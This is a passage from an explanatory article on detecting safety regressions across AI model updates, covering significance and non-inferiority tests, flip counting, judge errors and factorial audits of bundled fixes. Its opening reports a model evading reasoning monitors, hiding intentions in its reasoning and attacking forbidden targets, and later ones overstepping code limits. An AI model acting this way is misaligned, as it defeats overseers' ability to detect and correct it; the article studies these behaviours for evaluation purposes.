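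Astra's most important reported loss is in monitorability, which these scores don't include. Monitorability is how well an overseer, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour, particularly by reading the reasoning that the monitored model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decrease among its seven main points, alongside the gains in robustness and alignment. Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information, and the model could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

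One measure of the change is how well a model can control its reasoning on request, such as by writing in alternating capitals or thinking about something unrelated. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly trained Astra to produce reasoning that looks good to a grader, and was still investigating the cause. Robustness improved at the same time as monitorability got worse, but no published evidence shows that one caused the other.

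Earlier changes to the tests make the longer trend harder to follow. GPT-5.4 had done markedly worse than GPT-5 on two groups of monitorability tests, Memory and Anti-scheming. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably reflected faulty grading, and it stopped using both groups until it could repair them. That decision was reasonable, but OpenAI then called GPT-5.5's monitorability average comparable to that of its other recent models, and this average left out the tests on which GPT-5.4 had declined.

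Lower monitorability also makes some of Astra's better scores harder to trust. To forecast Astra's behaviour inside the company, OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Less serious flags were also rarer overall for Astra, although flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were more common. But the monitor based its flags on the models' reasoning. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

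Tests that count actions avoid this problem, and Astra did well on those too. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Astra was less restrained in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose results OpenAI includes in the card. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this had affected the model's actions.

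## When is a fall in one category more than noise?

Many of the category losses in the system cards were only a few points. A category score is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, so the same model would have scored slightly higher or lower on a different set of 200 prompts about self-harm. A developer who compares two versions category by category has to decide which falls reflect a change in the model.

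The standard tool is a significance test. It gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A test can also miss a real loss. Its power is the probability that it will detect a loss of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

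### Why splitting the results weakens the test

Suppose that each version answers its own sample of n prompts, with true success rates p₁ and p₂. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

To reach 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

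Reliably detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts per model. With 200 prompts per model, the test reliably detects only falls of about 8 points or more, and it would miss a 2-point fall 87% of the time.

A benchmark with 2,400 prompts can detect an overall fall of about 1.9 points, but if it divides them equally among twelve categories, a fall in one category has to be about 8 points to be detected. The category scores that reveal masked losses are much noisier than the overall score. A real loss can fail to reach statistical significance, so OpenAI's remark that GPT-5.5's falls were not significant doesn't rule out real losses.

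Detecting a change in rare failures takes even larger samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight safety test suites. AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, and HarmBench has an 18.7% chance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A perfect score doesn't rule out failures either. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts in a row, and a clean result on 200 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

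All these figures assume independent prompts. Developers often write a few seed requests and generate many variants of each, and a model that fails on one variant will probably fail on others. If 200 prompts consist of 20 seeds with ten variants each, and results within each family of variants have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large as for independent prompts (1 + 9 × 0.3). The 200 prompts then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) allows for this in its multilingual safety tests by resampling whole families of prompts to calculate uncertainty.

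K-Steering's results on Llama-3.1-8B include one clear loss and one doubtful one. Wang and colleagues used 200 prompts per category, which gives the 16.5-point fall on self-harm a standard error of 4.04 points. Dividing the fall by its standard error gives a z of about 4.1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 20,000 tests. For the 3.5-point fall on sexual content, z is about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time (p = 0.30). The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 3, so the data are compatible with either a serious loss or no loss.

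### Ruling out a loss

Under a significance test, a new version passes unless the data show that it is worse, so testing less makes a pass more likely. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin m, the largest loss the developer would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the developer has to set this margin before seeing the data. The new version passes if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below m.

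Suppose both versions score 95% on 200 prompts. The observed loss is zero, but its confidence interval runs from −4.3 to 4.3 points. Because that interval includes losses larger than 2 points, the new version fails a test with a 2-point margin. An unchanged model would need about 1,900 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of passing. A model that had really lost 1 point would need about 8,200, because its true loss would be only 1 point below the margin.

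The two tests measure different things, and all four combinations of results are possible. The first three rows below are invented examples, and the last is K-Steering's self-harm result.

| 95% interval for the loss, in points | Significant fall? | Loss of 2 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| −4.3 to 4.3 | No | No |
| 8.6 to 24.4 | Yes | No |

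If a developer reports only whether the fall was significant, readers can't tell the first row from the third, though only the first gives good evidence of safety.

Published claims that two models are equivalent rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compression had left a model's performance essentially unchanged, and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance. Singh concludes that the published evidence can't establish these claims, not that they are false.

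Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm. A 2-point drop from 95% to 93% raises failures by 40%, but a drop from 99% to 97% triples them. A developer might reasonably set a tighter margin for categories where the model already scores high or where a single failure is severe.

Small losses can also accumulate. Ten successive patches that each lower a category's score by 1 point could all pass a 2-point margin and together lower it by 10, so the developer also has to compare each version with a fixed earlier one. *TAME* (2026) tested a related problem in a system that repeatedly edits its own prompt and keeps the edits that score better. In a stress test with small samples, 45% of the accepted edits brought no real gain, and in 7 of 10 runs a later prompt was more than 2 points worse than an earlier one. Adding a margin of one standard error to the rule for accepting edits prevented such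 falls. The system then accepted a third as many edits and ended with almost the same total gain (3.4 points instead of 3.7).

### Testing many categories at once

Each category tested is another chance of a false alarm. With nine independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but with 200 prompts per category it raises the smallest reliably detectable fall from about 8 points to 11. The Holm correction is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With many comparisons, it still makes small effects considerably harder to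 detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, compares 37 models in 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, the Holm correction raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

The p-value for K-Steering's self-harm result also needs correcting, because the result is the largest loss among 70 comparisons (ten methods in seven categories). Multiplying the p-value by 70 gives about 0.003, which is still strong evidence. The corrected p-value is about 0.04 for SafeSteer's 13-point loss on sexual content and about 0.06 for CAST's 12.5-point loss. These two losses differ by a single prompt in 200, so calling one real and dismissing the other would be a mistake.

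Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing if a developer releases a model only when every category passes, because a category with an unacceptable loss has at most a 2.5% chance of passing its own test. But a safe model will often fail. If each of nine unchanged categories has an 80% chance of passing, all nine pass only 13% of the time. Raising the chance that all nine pass to 80% takes roughly twice as many prompts in each category.

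Very small categories may be too noisy to assess separately. Partial pooling combines each category's own result with the average across categories, and gives the category's own result less weight when it is uncertain. If category i shows a change of yᵢ with standard error σᵢ, the average change is ȳ, and the true changes vary between categories with standard deviation τ, the estimate is

wᵢyᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)ȳ, with wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²).

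Suppose the average change is a gain of 1 point and τ is 3 points. A category with 50 prompts falls by 10 points, with a standard error of 6. The weight on that fall is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1, a loss of 1.2 points. If the category had 1,000 prompts and the same observed fall, the estimate would be a loss of about 8.2 points.

Partial pooling makes extreme results in small categories less misleading on average, but it can also bring masking back. It moves the estimate of a real 10-point fall in a small category towards the gains elsewhere. This assumes that the categories tend to change together, which the steering results give good reason to doubt. A developer who uses partial pooling should also publish the raw result and the interval. In this example, the interval around the pooled estimate still runs from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of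 4.

### Counting the prompts that changed

The calculations so far treat the two versions' results as independent. But developers usually give both versions the same prompts, which allows a more informative comparison. A negative flip is a prompt that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the number of correct answers to 1,000 prompts rises from 900 to 920.

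| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The gain of 20 is the difference between 70 positive and 50 negative flips. The two totals alone are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 80, so gains can hide losses within a category just as they do across categories.

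Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the measure, divides the number of negative flips by the number of all prompts, which gives 5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of prompts the old version got right, which gives 5.6%. The second rate is easier to compare across categories with different starting scores.

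McNemar's test uses only the prompts that flipped. If the two versions are equally safe, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that in a category of 200 prompts, 14 flips are negative and 2 are positive, so the score falls by 6 points. The chance of 14 or more heads in 16 tosses is

(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 0.0021,

and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.004. That is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for nine categories. If the score fell from 95% to 89%, the unpaired test would give p ≈ 0.03, which would not survive the correction.

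Pairing helps less when more answers flip. To detect a 2-point fall, a paired test needs about 780 prompts if 4% of them flip, but about 1,950 if 10% flip, which is close to the 2,200 per model that an unpaired test needs. Singh found that certifying that a compressed model scores within 2 points of the original typically takes 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a harder test, because compression flips fewer of the GPQA answers. Pairing can't make up for having very few prompts in a category. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, has 45 scenarios in each condition. If 10 of them flip, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 18.5 points, and this minimum grows as more scenarios flip.

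*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to several benchmarks. Its pooled test adds up the flips across all benchmarks, so gains on one can cancel losses on another. Its "max drop" test finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulates fair coin tosses on every benchmark to see how often chance would produce a worst result at least that extreme. The simulation already accounts for the number of benchmarks.

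The two tests gave different results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to eight-bit parameters. Overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and the pooled test showed no significant drop (p = 0.21), but the max drop test gave p = 0.014. That could still be a false alarm, since Kübler and colleagues tested ten variants of this model. But the pooled test is poorly suited to finding this kind of loss. In their simulations, it was most powerful when a loss affected every benchmark, while the max drop test was most powerful when a loss affected only one.

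### What studies of model updates have found

In the first work on negative flips, Yan and colleagues describe two copies of an image recognition network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images without changing the score. They reduced these flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on examples the old one had classified correctly. In a similar comparison, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged.

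Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in BERT, an earlier language model. A larger version of BERT was 0.35 points more accurate at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but 2.8% of the answers were negative flips. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied applications built on large language models such as Llama and trained a small add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40% when the underlying model changed. They also counted cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

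Recent models still have the problem. Sheng and Lu examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but in every one the new version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval coding problems that the old version had solved. On multiple-choice questions, flips occurred mostly where the old version was unsure, but on HumanEval its confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which answers would flip. A developer therefore can't find most of the losses by rechecking only the questions where the old version was unsure.

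A small net change in accuracy can hide many flipped answers. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they still got different questions right.

These studies show that a stable score is weak evidence of stable behaviour, but they measured knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they don't establish how common negative flips are in categories of harm. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a measure better suited to patches. The developer declares in advance which decisions an update should change, and every changed decision outside that scope counts as "leakage". The measure doesn't require anyone to label answers as right or wrong, but it can't distinguish an accidental improvement from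 a loss.

### False regressions

Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability q, two independent runs produce a negative flip with probability q(1 − q) and a positive flip with the same probability. For q = 0.9, that is 9% each. Random variation therefore raises the negative flip rate above zero but doesn't favour either direction, which is why McNemar's test compares the two kinds of flip. To interpret a raw negative flip rate, a developer has to run the old version twice and measure the negative flip rate between those runs.

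Turning off the random choice doesn't remove all the variation. When Kübler and colleagues reran an identical model this way, 1.3% of the results flipped because of tiny rounding differences. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) left the random choice on and compared single answers to safety prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers. A single answer matched that verdict on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it on 95%.

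Asking each question several times reduces this noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller (2024) in which sampling more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 questions ten times each and counted a change on a question as real only if it was more than 1.96 times its estimated error. But repeated answers can't make up for having too few prompts, because they don't show how the model would handle other requests in the category.

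Errors by the judge model can hide regressions as well as create them. Suppose a judge catches a share a of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share b of the safe ones. If neither share changes between versions, a rise of Δu in the true unsafe rate appears as

(a − b)Δu.

If a judge flags 80% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, a 4-point rise in unsafe answers looks like 3 points. A false regression appears when the judge starts flagging more safe answers. If the new version's style makes the judge flag 6% of safe answers instead of 2%, measured harm rises by almost 4 points with no change in safety. In an extreme case, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a judge marking single-letter answers as unsafe.

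Replacing the judge between versions is even riskier, because judges with similar overall rates can disagree widely within a category. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) had three judge models label the same answers. ShieldGemma marked 16.9% as unsafe overall and WildGuard 19.6%. On fraud, however, ShieldGemma marked 0.2% and WildGuard 16.2%, while on chemical weapons ShieldGemma marked 33% and WildGuard 19%. A developer who switched from ShieldGemma to WildGuard would see a large regression on fraud and a large improvement on chemical weapons even if the model had not changed.

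Even one judge can be inconsistent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that typical judges change about 5% of their verdicts when they reassess the same material. Small judges can also miss the worst failures. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that their smallest judge rated as minor or passing 44% of the failures that a much stronger reference judge rated as severe.

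Changes to the test can look like changes in the model. During automated testing of safety instructions, *Enmo Safety* (2026) initially rejected a proposed change because a platform error had removed one row from its results. Both versions had one unsafe answer, but 1 in 89 is a higher rate than 1 in 90, so the program recorded a regression. Singh gives a much larger example from a maths test, where a different rule for extracting the final answer moved a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. Developers can avoid both errors by rescoring the old and new versions with the same prompts, judge and extraction rule, and comparing only the prompts where both have a valid result.

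## How can an audit find which fix caused a loss?

Once a developer has confirmed a real loss in one category, finding the fix responsible is difficult if several changes reached users at about the same time. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of its answers. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2025) reported a similar episode the year before, in which three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic produced complaints that pointed to no single cause.

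These were losses of ability, but a loss of safety would be just as hard to trace from complaints. An audit tests the changes in planned combinations before release, while the developer can still switch each one on and off.

### Setting the terms

The developer first freezes the old model, the test prompts, the judge and the scoring rule, along with the system prompt and settings that customers will get, because small differences in the setup can hide a fault. Anthropic missed the deletion bug even when it tested public versions of Claude Code, because an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers get.

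Next, the developer lists the protected categories and the largest acceptable loss in each. The developer has to set these limits before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen a 4-point loss will be tempted to set the limit at 5.

A protected category also needs more than one test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination. During training they added a steering vector for the same trait, so that the parameters would not have to learn it. They then removed the vector and scored the models on three sets of harmful requests. With the sycophancy data, stronger steering lowered Qwen2.5-14B's harm score on StrongREJECT from 67% to 61%, left it at 48% on HarmBench, and raised unsafe compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run.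 A developer who had listed only one of these tests could have recorded a gain, no change or a large loss, depending on the test.

### Auditing the invented bundle

In the invented example, the developer tests fixes A and B on 1,000 prompts in each category and allows no loss greater than 5 points. The developer tests the old model, A alone, B alone and the bundle, then compares the bundle with each single-fix version. The next table shows each fix's effect in percentage points, first when added to the old model and then when added to a model that already has the other fix.

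| Category | A alone | A on top of B | B alone | B on top of A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | +16 | +16 | +4 | +4 | +20 |
| Privacy | −8 | −8 | +12 | +12 | +4 |
| Self-harm | −4 | −10 | −4 | −10 | −14 |
| Fraud | +8 | +8 | +4 | +4 | +12 |

The last column shows the loss on self-harm but shows privacy as a gain. The columns for A show the 8-point privacy loss that B masked. On self-harm, each fix alone stays within the 5-point limit, but the bundle exceeds it by 9 points. The table also shows that the fixes interact, with each doing 6 points more damage when the other is present.

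An interaction is harder to measure than a simple loss because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If each version answered its own sample of 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the self-harm interaction would run from about −10.4 to −1.6 points. With 200 prompts per version, it would run from about −16 to +4, so the developer could not tell whether the fixes interact.

The bundle therefore fails on self-harm, and A alone fails on privacy. B alone is the best candidate for release because its measured losses stay within the limit in every category and it raises the mean by 4 points. It hasn't passed yet because the interval for its 4-point loss on self-harm runs from about 1 to 7, so the true loss could exceed the 5-point limit. Ruling that out would take roughly 8,000 prompts per version if the measured loss stayed at 4, or fewer with paired prompts. The developer could also repair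 B to reduce this loss.

### What each design costs

The number of versions to test depends on how much the developer wants to learn. These counts include the old model.

| Design | Versions for 3 fixes | Versions for 5 fixes | What it measures in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 2 | 2 | The bundle's total effect |
| Each fix alone, plus the bundle | 5 | 7 | Separate effects, and one total for all interactions |
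| Leave-one-out | 5 | 7 | Each fix's effect when all the others are present |
| Each fix alone and each left out | 8 | 12 | Both of these effects for every fix |
| Half of all combinations | 5 | 17 | Average effects, mixed with some interactions |
| Full factorial | 8 | 32 | Every effect and every interaction |

Before-and-after testing is easy, but its result depends on which model the developer uses as the baseline. In the study by Tang and colleagues, steering cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the baseline was Qwen2.5-7B already fine-tuned on the hallucination data. When the same model was fine-tuned on the sycophancy data instead, its rate without steering was only 20%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data damaged refusals and that steering mostly counteracted the damage. This is an inference, because they did not report the original model's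 scores on these tests, which would have shown how much damage the data did.

Testing each fix alone and then the bundle gives the total interaction, but with three or more fixes it doesn't show which of them interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calculates this total for three features of a prompt by subtracting the baseline and the three separate effects from the actual score. The remainder combines three pairwise interactions with one that needs all three features, so a harmful interaction of 6 points and a helpful one of 6 points could cancel. The study also tests each feature at three levels instead of two, which raises the number of combinations from 8 to 27. The number grows in the same way when a developer tests several strengths of each steering direction.

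Testing each fix alone and then leaving each one out of the full bundle is a good compromise. For three fixes, this covers all eight combinations, and for ten it takes 22 versions instead of 1,024. If a fix has a different effect alone than in the full bundle, it must interact with another fix, and the developer can then test it in pairs. A fix that has the same effect in both cases may still interact with others, because two of its interactions might cancel.

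The amount of work also depends on the kind of fix. An auditor can switch off a steering direction, a learned prefix or a line in a system prompt without retraining, so testing another combination requires only more test runs. But each combination of fine-tuning goals needs its own training run, and if the developer applies the fixes in sequence, each order produces another model.

### When leave-one-out ablation misleads

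Leave-one-out ablation measures what happens when the developer removes one fix from a bundle and keeps the rest. Anthropic used it to find the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no regression. After release, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing it from the full prompt measured its effect in that combination, which was enough to justify deleting it.

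Leave-one-out ablation can mislead readers who treat its results as each fix's share of the loss. In the invented bundle, removing either A or B alone recovers 10 points on self-harm. Those recoveries add up to 20 points, but the total loss is only 14. The sum counts the 6-point interaction twice because removing either fix eliminates it.

Redundant fixes cause the opposite error. Arif and colleagues' toxicity and bias patches, described earlier, each removed nearly all of Llama-2-7B's toxicity. With the toxicity patch first, removing either patch from the pair raises the toxicity score by only about 0.01, so each looks almost useless, but removing both would raise it by 0.74. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a component's measured contribution falls to zero because the remaining components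 still do the whole job. *ModelLens* (2026) found a milder case in a system that recommends models, where a model's name and description each helped a lot alone but added much less together.

Two fixes can also each cause the same loss. If A and B each lowered the self-harm score by 10 points alone, and by only 10 points together, removing one would recover nothing, so leave-one-out ablation would attribute none of the loss to either.

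Psychotherapy research has had the same limitation. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial that split a treatment for depression into three parts. Every patient received the first part, which gets people to be more active. Some also received the second, and some received all three. The groups did about equally well. Because no group went without the first part, the trial could not measure its effect, although some readers concluded that it was sufficient. The trial also measured the second part only in patients who already had the first. A full factorial trial would have had eight groups, one for each combination of the parts, including none.

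Ablation results may not carry over to another model either. *SafeRedirect* (2026) removed parts of a safety prompt one at a time on three models. Permission to fail the task deliberately mattered on all three, but the importance of the other two principles varied greatly between models.

### Testing every combination

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tests measured question answering and maths, not safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding reflection to tool use lowered the question-answering score by 0.040 over ten runs. When the agent also used structured reasoning, adding reflection raised the score by 0.005. A developer who tested reflection in only one of these settings could misjudge its effect in the other.

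Repeated runs also matter because a single run can exaggerate an effect. In the single run that covered all 32 combinations, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.067, while removing it from the full set lowered the score by 0.068, so its effect seemed to reverse almost exactly. Over ten runs, the first effect shrank to 0.018 and was no longer statistically significant.

A full set of results allows a fairer division of credit and blame. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, comes from adding the fixes one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the score when a given fix joins. (The order here is only a way of averaging the test results, not the order in which the developer applies the fixes.) For k fixes, the value for fix i is

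φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [s(S with i) − s(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other fixes, |S| is the number of fixes in it and s is the score. With two fixes, this is the average of a fix's effect alone and its effect on top of the other. On self-harm, A and B each get (−4 − 10) / 2 = −7, and the two values add up to the actual loss of 14. On privacy, A gets −8 and B gets +12.

However, the average hides the interaction. Two fixes that each independently lower the score by 7 points would get the same values as A and B, but removing one would recover 7 points instead of 10. An audit report should therefore give the interaction next to the Shapley values. The shares can also fail to add up if the developer reruns a version for each comparison, because the model's random choices change the score each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that random sampling can break some of the method's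 guarantees, and describes how to store and reuse each result.

Liu's results also give some reason not to test every combination. A model that adds up five separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 versions, and including pairwise interactions made its predictions worse. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, partly because versions without it had no proper way to submit an answer, so the good overall fit is weak evidence that the smaller effects simply add up.

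### Testing half the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the combinations, usually a half or a quarter. Every version contributes to the estimate for every fix, so the developer can use fewer prompts per version and still estimate the average effects well. But the developer can no longer tell some effects apart.

Suppose the developer adds a third fix, C, which has no effect on self-harm at all. One half of the eight combinations consists of A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Their self-harm scores are 86, 86, 90 and 76. The estimated effect of C is the average score with C minus the average score without it:

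(90 + 76)/2 − (86 + 86)/2 = −3.

With this design, an audit would attribute a 3-point loss to C, a harmless fix. The loss comes from the interaction between A and B, which can't be distinguished from an effect of C in these four versions. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, describes this drawback of the design. With three factors, every main effect is mixed with the interaction between the other two, so a half fraction is a poor choice for three fixes.

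The problem is milder with five fixes, where a half fraction has 16 versions. Each fix's average effect mixes only with an interaction among the other four, and each pair's interaction mixes with one among the other three. Researchers usually assume that these larger interactions are small. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, the protocol of a clinical trial with five components, accepts this mixing because the researchers' theory of the treatment predicts no sizeable interaction among three or more components. Developers have no comparable theory to predict how safety fixes interact.

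*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) applied this design to five changes in how small language models are built and trained, measuring how well the models predict text. Sengupta trained each of the 16 combinations twice. One change, an attention gate, reduced the prediction error by 0.019 when added alone, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was close to zero, so testing it alone would have overstated its value. Most of the gains combined, but several small interactions appeared in both sets of runs. Repeating the runs showed how much the results vary by chance, but it could not separate effects that the design mixes together.

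Those 16 combinations included all five changes together but not the unchanged model, which Sengupta trained separately. When the number of fixes is odd, a standard half fraction contains either the unchanged model or the full bundle, but not both. An audit needs both, so the table of designs lists 5 and 17 versions instead of 4 and 16.

### Reading the failures

Scores can show which category got worse and which fix caused it, but the developer still has to find out what the model is doing wrong. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent is a detailed example of how to do this. OpenAI cut off records of real coding work inside the company at fixed points and had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue from there. A simulator replaced outside tools, so neither model could affect real systems. The simulation was fairly convincing, because when another model had to choose between a real record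 and a simulated one, it picked the real one only 52.5% of the time.

A monitor then sorted each model's next turn into a type of misalignment and rated its severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all the problems were low severity, and both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases. To find out what had changed, OpenAI sorted the flagged cases into subcategories according to what the user was doing and what harm the model did. After human review, these subcategories covered 86.4% of the flags. The ones that increased significantly included cases where GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user was only asking questions.

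These descriptions are far more useful for repairing a model than knowing only that its misalignment rate is higher. A developer can write new tests for each behaviour and look for training examples that might have encouraged it. The analysis compares two complete models, so it doesn't identify which change in training made the behaviours more common. The remaining 13.6% of the flags fall outside the subcategories and could include an unusual failure.

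### Repairing or rejecting the bundle

The simplest repair is to remove the fix that causes the loss, but that fix may also be hiding another fault. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, engineers removed a workaround from the code that chooses the model's words because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Removing B from the invented bundle would similarly expose A's loss on privacy.

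A developer can also weaken a fix, retrain it with a limit on losses in the damaged category, or remove the harmful part of a steering vector. Each of these changes creates a new component, which the developer has to test both alone and in the bundle. The repair may only partly work. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, removing the refusal-related part of a vector reduced its effect on safety but did not eliminate it. If the repaired version still exceeds a limit, the developer should reject it rather than raise the limit.

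### Using forecasts to choose the first tests

When there are many possible side effects, a developer has to decide which to test first. The forecasts by Ong and colleagues can help with steering directions because they need only ordinary answers from the unsteered model. A good testing order is worthwhile because some directions have many more side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. A developer could first test the categories with the largest predicted losses, then those that tend to change under any steering, and finally a random sample of the rest to see how much the forecast misses.

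Forecasts can't replace the tests, even apart from their errors in sign and size. With the linear map W and the probe r described earlier, the forecast for two steering directions at once is

W(d₁ + d₂) · r = Wd₁ · r + Wd₂ · r.

The forecast effect of the pair is always the sum of the separate forecasts, so the forecast interaction is always zero. Even with perfect forecasts for A and B alone, the developer would expect the bundle to lose 8 points on self-harm, when it actually loses 14. Ong and colleagues tested their forecasts only on single directions.

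### Can small models stand in for large ones?

A developer who can't afford to train a large model with every combination of fixes might test the combinations on a small one. Sengupta's 32 training runs used models with about 50 million active parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has. Such tests can reveal interactions worth checking, but the results may not hold at full size. In single runs by Liu, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and raised it by 0.072 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Small tests can also miss software bugs. Sengupta found one, missed by tests at smaller widths, that let the model see the next word it was supposed to predict.

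Small models are therefore better for choosing which combinations to test than for approving a release. The developer still has to test the final bundle on the full-size model in every protected category, along with any pair of fixes that the small-model tests flagged.

### Tests that become targets

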